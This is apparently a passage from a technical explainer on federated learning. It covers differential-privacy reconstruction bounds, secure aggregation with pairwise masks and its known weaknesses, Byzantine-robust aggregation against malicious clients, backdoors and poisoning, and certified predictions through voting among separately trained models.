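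The bound depends on one more number, κ, the probability that the attacker's best guess would succeed without the model. For a plate with four unknown digits, all equally likely, κ is 1/10,000. If T is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, then

γ ≤ κ · e^ε

The proof is short. Imagine that the server had trained on some unrelated record instead of Z. The model would contain no information about Z, so the attacker would succeed with probability at most κ. Swapping the unrelated record for Z changes one record, and differential privacy lets that multiply the probability of any outcome, including a successful guess, by at most e^ε. (If δ is above zero, the same argument gives κ·e^ε + δ.)

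### Why a large ε can still help

For n equally likely candidates, Balle and colleagues cite a slightly tighter bound from research on information leakage, which works out to e^ε / (n + e^ε − 1). It limits the attacker's chance of picking the right candidate as follows.

| ε | 2 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1 billion candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50% | 0.01% | 0.0000001% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.03% | 0.0000003% |
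| 4 | 98% | 0.5% | 0.000005% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 12 | 99.999% | 94% | 0.02% |

The column for two candidates describes membership inference. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly needs very little help to become nearly certain, so only a small ε protects against them. If the initial chance is one in a billion, the attacker is still almost certain to fail after the model has improved their odds by a factor of 2,981. Balle and colleagues also prove a converse, that a procedure that resists exact reconstruction strongly enough for every pair of candidates must be differentially private.

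For high-dimensional data, the probabilities become extremely small. Suppose the record is a picture with 784 pixels and the attacker knows only that its pixel vector has length at most 1. The chance of blindly guessing the picture to within a distance of 0.5 is at most 0.5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Even ε = 100 raises this bound only to about 10⁻¹⁹³.

Real attackers know more than this. Someone reconstructing pictures of faces knows what faces look like, and someone after a patient's record may already have the name, the age and a short list of likely diagnoses. The value of κ describes the attacker's knowledge, which the trainer can't control and which can grow after the model's release. A differential privacy guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, but a reconstruction bound with a large ε holds only for attackers who know little enough. In the cardiovascular study with ε ≈ 13.4, leaving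 δ aside, an attacker facing a billion equally likely records would succeed less than 0.07% of the time. For a single field with 10,000 equally likely values, the same ε allows a success rate of up to 98.5%.

The reason to consider a large ε at all is accuracy. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, fine-tuned an image classifier that reached 93.9% accuracy without noise. It reached 89.1% at ε = 10 but only 61.9% at ε = 1. They also derived a tighter bound directly from the noise. When every step uses all the records and adds Gaussian noise, it has the same form as the limit on membership inference in Gaussian differential privacy, with κ in place of the false-positive rate:

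γ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ)

For the newest Gboard model, μ is 0.66. If someone has typed a four-digit door code on one phone, an attacker's chance of guessing it can rise from 0.01% to at most 0.11%. (An older bound for zCDP, by Balle and colleagues, gives just under 0.14%.) If the code is in a group chat on ten phones, μ is 6.6 and the limit is 99.8%.

Hayes and colleagues tested how close real attacks come to the theoretical limit. Without a list of candidates, their attack on small colour photographs began to work well only at an ε between 1,000 and 10,000. With a list, the attacker calculated the gradient of each candidate, compared it with the noisy gradients from training, and chose the best match. This worked much better, and success rates came close to the limit, so the limit is nearly tight in those settings.

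They also varied the share of records used in each training step, adjusting the noise to keep ε at 4 and δ at 10⁻⁵. The attacker had ten candidates, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. When each step used 1% of the records, the limit on the attack's success rate was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each step used 99% of the records, the limit was 35% and the attack succeeded 32% of the time. As with membership inference, a single (ε, δ) pair does not determine the risk.

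### Secure aggregation with pairwise masks

Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates, so secure aggregation can hide the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) bases its protocol on having every pair of clients agree on a random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts.

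Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the mask 20, clients 1 and 3 on 35, and clients 2 and 3 on 50.

| Client | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +20, +35 | 60 |
| 2 | 7 | −20, +50 | 37 |
| 3 | 9 | −35, −50 | 24 (that is, −76 + 100) |

The server adds 60, 37 and 24, gets 121 and keeps 21, which is 5 + 7 + 9. Every mask has cancelled.

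The server learns nothing from the messages beyond the sum, 21. The values 1, 1 and 19 also add up to 21, and with masks 0, 59 and 36 they would have produced the same three messages. For any three values that add up to 21, exactly 100 sets of masks produce the messages 60, 37 and 24, so the messages give the server no reason to favor one combination of values over another.

Real updates are long lists of fractions, so clients first clip, scale and round them to whole numbers. The modulus has to exceed the largest possible sum, or the total would wrap around. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses 2³². To avoid exchanging masks with millions of entries, each pair of clients exchanges public keys and uses them to compute the same short secret (Diffie–Hellman key agreement). Each client then expands this secret into a long mask with a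 pseudorandom generator. For 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that a client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

To get a weighted mean, clients also mask their record counts. In the hospital example, the server would learn that the hospitals have 100 records in total and that their weighted parameters add up to 150, so the new model is 1.5. It could no longer work out that Hospital A's patients stay 5 days on average.

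### When a client drops out

Phones often disconnect. If client 3 disappears after agreeing on its masks, the server receives 60 + 37 = 97 from the other two clients, whose actual values add up to 12. The excess of 85 is the sum of the masks 35 and 50, which client 3 would have cancelled.

Clients prepare for dropouts with secret sharing. Each one splits its secret key into n shares and gives one to each of the others. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. When client 3 drops out, the server collects t shares of its key, recomputes the masks 35 and 50, and subtracts them.

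This repair creates a new problem. If client 3 was only slow, its message, 24, may arrive after the server has rebuilt the masks. The server can then calculate 24 + 35 + 50 = 109 and recover the value 9. A dishonest server could get the same result by claiming that client 3 had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues solved this with a second mask. Client 3 also adds a private random number, say 11, so its message is 35 instead of 24, and it gives the other clients shares of this number too. For each client, the server requests shares of the key if the client dropped out, or shares of the private number if it survived. An honest client never sends both kinds of share for the same client. If client 3's message arrives late, the server can compute only 35 + 35 + 50 = 120, or 20 modulo 100, and the private mask still hides the 9.

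The threshold t depends on how the server might behave. More than half of the clients is enough if the server is honest but curious. Bonawitz and colleagues set t at two thirds of the clients if the server may lie about who has dropped out, and at four fifths if the server can also read the memory of some clients. A higher threshold makes the protocol less tolerant of real dropouts, because a round fails when fewer than t clients remain.

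### The security claim

Cryptographers prove this kind of secrecy by simulation, which means showing that a program given only the permitted output could produce everything the server sees. In the example, the simulator gets only the sum, 21. It picks two random numbers, such as 83 and 52, and then the third number that makes the total come out right, 86. These three numbers have the same probability distribution as three real messages. The server could therefore calculate anything from the sum alone that it could calculate from the real messages.

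*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) proves this for the complete protocol. Let C be the server together with fewer than t clients, all of whom follow the protocol but pool what they see. An efficient simulator, given only the inputs of the clients in C and the sum of the other surviving clients' inputs, can produce output that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from what C sees. If fewer than t clients survive to the unmasking stage, the simulator works without the sum, so C learns nothing about the other clients' inputs.

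The proof replaces parts of the real protocol one at a time. It swaps the agreed keys for random ones, the encrypted shares for encryptions of zero, and the pseudorandom masks for truly random ones. An attacker who could detect any of these changes could also break the key agreement, the encryption or the pseudorandom generator. The claim therefore depends on standard assumptions about what attackers can compute. The proof is written for people to check, and computer-checked proofs are a separate line of work.

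Some protocols avoid computational assumptions. In the scheme of *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026), a server that colludes with up to T clients learns nothing beyond the sum, however much computing power it has. This requires more randomness, because short seeds no longer suffice. With N clients, the random keys total N(T + 1) times the length of an update, so ten hospitals that want protection even if three of them collude would have to generate 40 updates' worth of random numbers.

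### What the sum reveals

The simulation claim does not limit what the sum itself reveals. If only one person in a round has typed a rare word, the sum shows that somebody typed it. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged this in 2016, noting that the server still does not learn which users typed the word. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) keeps a parameter masked if too few clients contributed to it. Selected clients, called decryptors, supply the masks for the remaining parameters. A malicious server might list honest decryptors as dropouts to unmask more, so the decryptors abort if the list is longer than a fixed limit.

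The cascading attack shows how much information a sum can contain. If each client sends the gradient of one step on a batch of equal size, the sum is proportional to the gradient of one large batch containing all the clients' records. In the algebra of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, four clients with 32 images each are equivalent to one client with 128, apart from rounding. The server would get the images without knowing whose they were.

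Larger groups help, and two analyses measure by how much. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, bounded the mutual information between one client's update and the sum, which measures how much the sum tells the server about the update on average. For a single round with N clients, each using a batch of B records, their bound has the form

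information ≤ (d/2) · ln(N / (N − 1)) + C·d / ((N − 1)·B)

Here d is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, and C is a constant that depends on the gradients. d can be much smaller than the number of parameters. For large N, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/N. In an experiment with small colour photographs and 20 clients, the estimated leakage was below 5% of the information in a batch. The leakage grew as the server saw more rounds. The theorem assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, but hospitals with different patients do not.

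*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman et al., 2024) reports a much less reassuring result. In its attack, the server knows two candidate updates and must decide which one a client sent. The server treats the other clients' updates as noise, which looks roughly Gaussian for a large group, and estimates the shape of that noise by simulating the training. On census data, with 60 to 90 clients in the round and a model of only 210 parameters, the rates of mistaking each candidate for the other could both be as low as 0.5% at the same time. The attack did even better on handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters. These results are from the first round of training, when the server has the least information.

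Noise from other people's updates works badly because there is too little of it in too many dimensions. Under the simplifying assumptions of Ngo and colleagues, the sum protects a client like Gaussian noise with

μ ≥ 2·√(d / n)

where n is the number of other clients and d is now the number of parameters. To bring μ down to 1, which still allows a membership advantage of 0.38, a round needs at least four times as many clients as the model has parameters. That is 31,400 clients for the digits and four million for a model with a million parameters. The largest Gboard rounds had 6,500 phones. Sending the model in smaller pieces does not help, since the losses from the pieces add up again.

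The two results are more compatible than their titles suggest. In both, leakage depends on the number of dimensions divided by the number of clients. Elkordy and colleagues measure the average amount of information leaked about a whole batch of data, where a leak of 5% can look small. Ngo and colleagues measure whether a server can distinguish between two candidates it already has, chosen to be easy to tell apart, which requires only a little information. Secure aggregation with a large group may well make reconstruction hard in practice, but it does not by itself prevent membership inference or guarantee any value of ε.

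The sum does hide whose record it was. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a group of pharmaceutical companies that relied on this. One company could still discover that some other company had trained on a particular compound, but could not tell which company, as long as all of them took part in every round. If one company sits out a round and the signal disappears, the others know that company was the source. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) turns this into a general method, in which a server that follows the protocol combines the sums from many rounds to solve for each client's contribution. The simulation theorem covers only one run of the protocol, not a series of runs with changing participants.

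Only added noise provably limits the reconstruction of training data from an aggregated sum, and it doesn't protect against a party that sees the sum before the noise is added. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), the server recovers the exact sum and then adds the noise, so a client's contribution is hidden from the server only by being summed with the others. Distributed noise, which clients add in shares before aggregation, also protects against the server if enough clients add their shares.

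The same limits apply to other ways of computing a private sum. Rizzini and colleagues list homomorphic encryption (which allows addition of encrypted numbers), general multi-party computation and protected hardware. All three can hide the individual updates but reveal the total.

### Colluding clients and malicious servers

If clients 1 and 2 give their values to the server, it subtracts 5 and 7 from 21 and gets client 3's value. The theorem allows for this, since the simulator receives the sum of the values of the clients outside C, which here is client 3's value alone. A client's value is therefore hidden only among the values of clients who are not colluding. If t or more clients collude, the theorem no longer applies, because they hold enough shares to unmask every client's value.

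A malicious server can create fake clients to collude with. It also carries all the messages between clients, so it can pose as client 2 when communicating with client 1. The 2017 version of the protocol is proven secure against such a server, but it requires an independent registry of the clients' public keys and an extra round in which clients sign the list of survivors, so that the server cannot send them different lists. In 2016, Bonawitz and colleagues had accepted the risk during the key exchange, arguing that phones often have no such registry. They noted that the code for that stage is small, so outsiders could audit it or run it on attested hardware.

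*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a server can defeat even a perfect protocol with honest clients by sending them different models. To get client 1's records, the server sends client 1 the normal model and sends the others a model whose first-layer biases are so negative that no neuron in that layer is ever active. The other clients' gradients for that layer are zero, so the sum for the layer is client 1's gradient, however many clients are in the round. The server can then apply the division derived at the start of this section. The protocol's proof remains correct, since it guarantees only that the server learns no more than the sum of what clients submit, whether or not they trained the same model.

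Before training, clients could compare fingerprints of the models they received and refuse to train if the fingerprints differ. That would stop this attack, but not one in which the server sends every client the same manipulated model, as in the stronger version of the cascading attack.

### Cost and side effects

In the original protocol, every pair of clients shares a mask, which makes about 50 million pairs for 10,000 clients. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduced the work per client so that it grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of clients. As *DisAgg* (2026) explains, each client exchanges masks and secret shares only with its neighbours in a random network. With 100 neighbours each, 10,000 clients form only 500,000 pairs, and the server's total work grows as N log N instead of N². The protocol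 for clinical EEG data handles dropouts in a similar way, by rebuilding a missing client's key from its neighbours' shares. Relying on a small group of neighbours requires assuming that the server does not control all of them. If it does, it can remove all of the client's masks, however many honest clients there are elsewhere.

Masks also prevent the server from checking individual updates. If Hospital A sends 103 instead of 3, the server still receives a random-looking number, so it cannot clip or reject the bad update. For the same reason, the pharmaceutical companies found it harder to measure how much each member's contribution helped. To help the server limit bad updates, clients can attach a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden update is within the permitted size.

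## Convergence despite malicious clients

A size limit on updates stops a malicious client from moving the model far in one round, but the client can push in the same direction every round. A server that can read the individual updates has a stronger defence, which is to replace the average with a rule that gives outliers little influence. Researchers have proved a minimum quality for the resulting model, as long as few enough clients are malicious.

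### The guarantee

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, define the guarantee as follows. At most f of the n clients are malicious, and the server does not know which. Let L(w) be the average loss of a model w on the honest clients' data, with every honest client counting equally. A training algorithm is (f, ϱ)-robust if its output ŵ satisfies

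E[L(ŵ)] − min L ≤ ϱ

whatever the malicious clients send. The expectation covers the algorithm's own randomness.

The definition excludes the malicious clients' data because these clients can claim to hold anything. With equal weights, the server also does not need to rely on clients' reports of how many records they hold.

Even honest training of a neural network may not find the lowest possible loss, so most theorems bound the squared length of the gradient of L instead of the excess loss. A small gradient means the model is close to a point where honest training would stop, which may not be a good model. In the hospital example, the two measures are equivalent because the excess loss is exactly half the squared length of the gradient.

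### Rules that resist outliers

Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and the last one is malicious. The mean of the honest values is 1.0, but the mean of all five is 20.8. The malicious client can set the overall mean to any value m by sending 5m − 4. Other aggregation rules give results much closer to the honest mean on the same numbers.

| Rule | What the server does | Result | κ if f = 1 | κ if f = 10 |
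|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all updates | 20.8 | none | none |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 1.0 | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest | 1.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Krum | Picks the one update that is closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates | 1.0 | 1.02 | 1.27 |

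The last two columns rate each rule for 100 clients, using formulas for the coefficient κ (explained below) that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derived in *Fixing by Mixing*. The ratings leave out constant factors.

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, which can hide an attack. If colluding clients shift each of 10,000 parameters by 0.1, no single value looks odd, but the whole update moves a distance of 10. Honest clients' updates may differ by just as much, but usually in scattered directions, while the colluders all push the same way.

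Filtering by covariance looks for such a shared direction. In the version by Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, every update starts with a weight of 1. The server computes the weighted mean and finds the direction in which the updates vary most. It then lowers each update's weight according to the update's squared distance from the mean along that direction, which reduces the farthest update's weight to zero. It repeats these steps until the total weight falls below n − 2f, then returns the mean from the pass with the least variation. On the five numbers, the first pass removes the 100 and the second gives a mean of 1.0. The server needs to know only an upper limit on the number of malicious clients.

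### What a convergence proof needs

A good result on five numbers proves little about thousands of rounds. The proofs rely on a property called (f, κ)-robustness, where κ is unrelated to the guessing probability in the section on reconstruction. An aggregation rule F has this property if, for all updates x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

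where x̄ is the mean of the updates in S. In words, the rule's squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every S because any n − f of the clients might be the honest ones.

If the first four clients are honest, their spread is 0.005. The trimmed mean misses their average by 0.033, which gives a ratio of 0.22. If instead the client that sent 0.9 is malicious and the one that sent 100 is honest, the honest average is 25.8 and the ratio is 0.33. The plain mean has no finite κ, since a malicious client can increase the error without limit while the honest spread stays at 0.005. *Fixing by Mixing* also gives a lower bound for every rule, κ ≥ f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 when one of five clients is malicious.

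The proof also needs a limit on how much honest clients differ. Let G² be a bound, valid for every model w, on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. The server's step then differs from the honest one by at most √κ·G. As long as the true gradient is longer than this, the step still reduces the loss. Once the gradient is shorter, malicious clients may be able to cancel it. After R rounds of gradient descent, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the best model, chosen by a simple rule, satisfies

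squared gradient ≤ 4κG² + C/R

where C depends on the starting model and the shape of the loss. More rounds shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged.

The choice of rule matters even when attackers are rare. As f falls, κ approaches zero for the trimmed mean but stays near 1 for the median and for Krum, which uses only one client's update. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which the paper is named after, corrects this. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. Mixing turns four of the five numbers into 1.0 and the other into 25.8, and the trimmed mean then returns exactly 1.0. With this step, Krum and the geometric median also reach the smallest possible order of κ.

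### Honest outliers

No rule can remove the remaining error. Suppose ten hospitals train the average-stay model, at most two of them are malicious, and the server receives the following.

| | Hospitals 1–2 | Hospitals 3–8 | Hospitals 9–10 | Honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stay, judging by updates | 5 days | 2 days | 2 days | |
| Case I | Honest | Honest | Malicious | 2.75 days |
| Case II | Malicious | Honest | Honest | 2 days |

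In case I, hospitals 1 and 2 treat unusually ill patients, and the two malicious hospitals pose as ordinary ones. In case II, hospitals 1 and 2 invented the long stays they report. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must produce the same model. Its best choice is 2.375, which is wrong by 0.375 days in either case and gives a squared gradient of 0.14. Choosing 2 would be exactly right in case II but would ignore the real data from hospitals 1 and 2 in case I.

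In general, this construction gives an error of ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G², where G² is 1.69 here. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used the same idea of two indistinguishable cases to prove a lower bound for all algorithms. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, state the bound without privacy as

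squared gradient ≥ constant · f/(n − f) · G²

for some set of honest clients that differ by at most G. (Adding privacy raises it, as a later section explains.) If all honest clients have the same gradient, G is zero and a client that sends anything else gives itself away.

A server could do better with outside knowledge, such as a small trusted dataset. Some methods compute an update on this dataset and score each client by how well its own update agrees. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, leave these methods out of their theory because such a dataset is often unavailable. The dataset would also have to include patients like those of hospitals 1 and 2, or the server would still mistake those hospitals' patients for invented ones.

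### How different clients may be

The theorems make the strong assumption that G exists. It holds in the average-stay model because changing w shifts every hospital's gradient by the same amount. But *Robust Distributed Learning* shows that it fails for ordinary least-squares regression. For example, if two honest clients have gradients w and 0, the average squared distance from the mean gradient is w²/4, which grows without limit as w does.

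The paper uses a weaker condition, in which the spread may be as large as G² + B² times the squared average gradient. The two-client example satisfies it with G = 0 and B = 1. The price is a lower tolerance for attackers, since robustness is now possible only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

For B = 0 this is the familiar requirement of an honest majority. For B = 1 the limit is a third, and for B² = 2 it is a quarter.

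An experiment by Allouah and colleagues supports the lower limit. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and between one and nine malicious clients. With each of four robust rules, all combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, training failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. A server that cannot see the data or tell which clients are honest cannot reliably measure G or B, so it cannot easily check whether its system is within the limit.

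### How many clients are malicious

The server also has to choose a value for f. If f is smaller than the number of malicious clients, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose two of five clients are malicious and send 100, while the others send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Trimming one value from each end leaves a mean of 34.

Overestimating the number of malicious clients is safer than underestimating it, but it reduces accuracy. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a rule built for f̂ malicious clients still works when there are only f, but that its κ is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 100 clients, 5 of them malicious, this lower bound is 0.06 for a correct guess and 0.73 for a guess of 40.

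The limit has to hold in every round, too. Suppose a tenth of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random each round. At least half of the ten will be malicious in about 0.16% of rounds, or about five rounds in a run of 3,000. With thousands of clients per round, a malicious half is practically impossible.

A bigger problem is that f counts clients, and one person can create many of them, which is called a Sybil attack. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, point out that an attacker can simulate Android phones on a laptop instead of breaking into real ones. Gboard's US English model has 13 million real devices, so an attacker would need about 1.4 million fake ones to make up a tenth of the clients. That is a large number, but stealing as many phones would be far harder. Fake clients are a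 much smaller risk among hospitals that sign contracts with one another.

Xie and colleagues defeated eight published defences using only fake clients, and in many cases the model ended up no better than random guessing. This does not contradict the theorems. Xie and colleagues note that the theorems' assumptions often fail in practice, and that a small change in a model's parameters can still cause a large change in its error rate. An aggregation rule cannot distinguish a thousand people from one person with a thousand accounts, so something outside the rule has to limit f, such as identity checks that make fake clients hard to create.

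### Backdoors

A model can satisfy the definition with ϱ = 0 and still contain a backdoor. Suppose a model classifies X-rays correctly, except that it labels every X-ray with a small white square in the corner "healthy". If no honest client has such an X-ray, the backdoor adds nothing to the honest loss. If one in 10,000 of the honest clients' X-rays has the square, the backdoor raises the error rate on their data by at most 0.01 percentage points.

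Robust aggregation may still make it harder to plant a backdoor, because the aggregation rule can limit the effect of the updates that create it. But convergence theorems do not guarantee this, since they only bound an average over honest data. Guarantees for single predictions, covered in the next section, address backdoors more directly.

### Tighter bounds

In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) split the error into a part that training can remove and a part that remains however long training runs. They proved lower bounds on the remaining error and on the number of gradients that clients must compute to remove the rest. They also designed algorithms that match both bounds up to logarithmic factors.

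Clients usually compute gradients on small random batches of their data, and the resulting noise gives attackers more room to hide. Ruan and colleagues found that without a countermeasure the lasting error is of order

κ(G² + σ²) / (1 − κB²)

where σ² bounds the variance of the noise. If each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, much of the noise cancels and the σ² term disappears from the lasting error. The G² term stays, because averaging over time does not make one hospital's patients more like another's.

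They also proved that this remaining error is unavoidable, in a limited sense. Their proof constructs a rule that makes the largest error its κ permits in every round. A proof that relies only on κ therefore cannot guarantee a smaller error, but a particular rule might still achieve one in practice.

Their experiments with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, showed the same pattern. Momentum improved the results under each of three attacks, but they still fell short of those from averaging only the honest updates. Some of this shortfall remained even without attackers when clients' data differed greatly, because a robust rule also discards or discounts honest updates in every round, whether or not anyone attacks.

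### Poisoned data and arbitrary updates

The theorems hold whatever malicious clients send. Many real attackers may only be able to corrupt their data, while unmodified software computes the update. One might expect a better guarantee against this weaker attack.

For training loss, the guarantee is essentially the same in both cases. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that the smallest achievable error has the same order. This is because, in the example of the ten hospitals, the malicious hospitals in either case could follow the protocol exactly with invented records, and the server could not tell them from honest ones.

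Farhadkhani and colleagues also considered clients that each have a few corrupted records. The damage then depends on how much records vary within a client, not on how much clients differ from each other. A few fully corrupted clients therefore usually do more damage than the same overall share of corrupted records spread across all clients.

The result changes if the attacker can alter only labels, for example by marking spam as legitimate email. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that, for a common type of classifier, false labels can shift a client's gradient only by a limited amount. If honest clients' gradients differ by about that much, the plain mean's error is of the best possible order. The trimmed mean's error bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f/n)², where f of the n clients are poisoned.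 This factor is about 1.6 when 10% of clients are poisoned and 25 when 40% are.

Peng and colleagues compared the mean with robust aggregation rules using ten clients, one of them poisoned. When each client held a single class of images, the mean gave the most accurate models. In that setting, a robust rule may discard the only honest client that has images of the digit seven. When they divided the images at random, the mean did clearly worse than the robust rules in the simplest of their tests. The mean is a sensible choice only if one is sure that attackers cannot send arbitrary updates, because a single client that sends them can ruin it.

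Arbitrary updates also harm performance on new data more than poisoned data does. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied instability, meaning how much the final model can change when one honest record changes. A model that depends heavily on single records tends to do worse on records it has not seen. With f malicious clients out of n, they analysed a rule that averages the n − f updates with the least variation in any direction. For convex losses, poisoned data adds instability of order f/(n − f). Arbitrary updates add at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) when a third or more of the clients are malicious. With 15 clients, these expressions are 0.5 and 1 for five malicious clients, and 0.88 and 2.6 for seven.

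The difference comes from the attacker's freedom to react. A client that poisons its data has to commit to the data before training, and the loss function limits the gradients the data can produce. A client that sends arbitrary updates can watch the shared model, notice the effect of a single changed record and switch to a different attack. In simulations with 15 clients, arbitrary updates did more harm than poisoned data at every number of malicious clients from one to seven. It is still an open question whether the gap is more than a constant factor when fewer than a third of clients are malicious.

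Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to make clients prove that their updates come from data they committed to in advance. This would limit an attacker to poisoning its data, but the server would still need a robust aggregation rule, because a client can commit to false records and train on them correctly.

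## Certificates that a prediction survives malicious clients

A convergence theorem limits a model's average loss, which doesn't help a patient whose own X-ray a backdoored model misreads. Some guarantees instead cover one input at a time. Let F(C, x) be the label that a system gives to input x after training with a set of clients C. The prediction is certified against k malicious clients if

F(C′, x) = F(C, x)

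for every C′ that differs from C in at most k clients, whatever those clients send. An X-ray with a white square in the corner is just another x, so the definition covers backdoors too. If honest training would label that X-ray "pneumonia" and the prediction has a certificate for three clients, no three clients can plant a backdoor that turns it into "healthy".

A certified prediction can still be wrong, because training without malicious clients may have produced the same wrong label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at k, the share of test inputs that the system labels correctly and whose certificates cover at least k malicious clients. This is a lower bound on the system's accuracy on the test set under any attack by k clients.

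Papers often compute the certificate from a training run with only honest clients, but a real server doesn't know whether all the clients in its run were honest. The argument usually works in reverse too. If no set of k clients could change the label that the actual run produced, then replacing the k malicious clients with honest ones would not have changed it either.

### A vote among separately trained models

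The simplest way to get such a certificate is to keep malicious clients away from most of the training. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into groups by hashing their user IDs. It trains a separate model on each group and gives an input the label that most of the models predict.

A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the winner has n_y votes and the runner-up n_z, the prediction is safe from

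⌊(n_y − n_z − t) / 2⌋

malicious clients, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The number t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 groups vote 40 to 8, with two votes for other labels. Fifteen malicious clients can bring the result to 25 to 23, which changes nothing. A sixteenth makes it 24 to 24, and the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule.

The proof holds however much clients' data differ, but it assumes that malicious clients cannot influence how clients are assigned to groups, so user IDs must stay fixed after registration. Each group also trains with a fixed random seed, so that a group without malicious clients produces exactly the same model whatever happens in the other groups.

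The formula counts a group as lost if it contains even one malicious client, so robust aggregation within groups does not strengthen the certificate for a given vote. In the FLCert tests, certified accuracy was similar with the mean, the median and the trimmed mean, and lower with Krum, whose models were less accurate.

In one test, 1,000 clients shared the MNIST handwritten digits evenly and formed 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, certified accuracy was 81%, or at most 74% when the digits were distributed less evenly. A single model trained by federated averaging has a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious, because that client can move the mean anywhere.

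A certificate can cover at most half as many malicious clients as there are groups. With 500 groups, the limit is 250 whether the system has a thousand clients or 13 million, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who can simulate a million phones.

### Overlapping groups

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), the forerunner of FLCert, used random groups of clients that could overlap. Cao, Jia and Gong start from an ideal system that trains a model for every possible group of a given size. With m malicious clients, a share s of these groups contains at least one of them. The winning label is safe if its lead over the runner-up, as a share of all votes, is greater than 2s. They proved that no stronger guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the groups train.

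Training a model for every group of ten clients is impractical, because 100 clients can form about 17 trillion such groups. The server instead trains a random sample of these models and computes a high-confidence lower bound on the winning prediction's share of the vote across all groups.

In the main test, 1,000 clients each held part of the MNIST digits, and the server trained 500 models on ten clients each. With 20 malicious clients, 18.4% of all possible ten-client groups contain at least one, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 37 percentage points. Certified accuracy was 88%.

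Because of the sampling, a certificate can occasionally be wrong. When Cao, Zhang and colleagues tested this variant, they allowed at most a 0.1% chance that one or more of the test set's certificates were wrong. On data from 30 smartphone users, 15 models were too few to certify predictions against even one malicious client. With 500 models of two users each, some predictions were certified against up to eight malicious clients, but each user had to help train about 33 models.

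### What the vote costs

Training hundreds of models need not require too much work from each client. In FLCert's disjoint groups, each client helps to train only one model, and a model for a few clients converges quickly. Cao, Zhang and colleagues compared FLCert with a single model trained for 1,000 rounds. Each round used a tenth of the clients, so each client took part in about 100 rounds. With the same 100 rounds per client, FLCert reached 73% certified accuracy on the less evenly distributed digits, just short of its 74% maximum.

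The greater burden comes afterwards, because the system has to store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction. A data centre could do this, but it is probably too much for a phone keyboard that suggests words as someone types.

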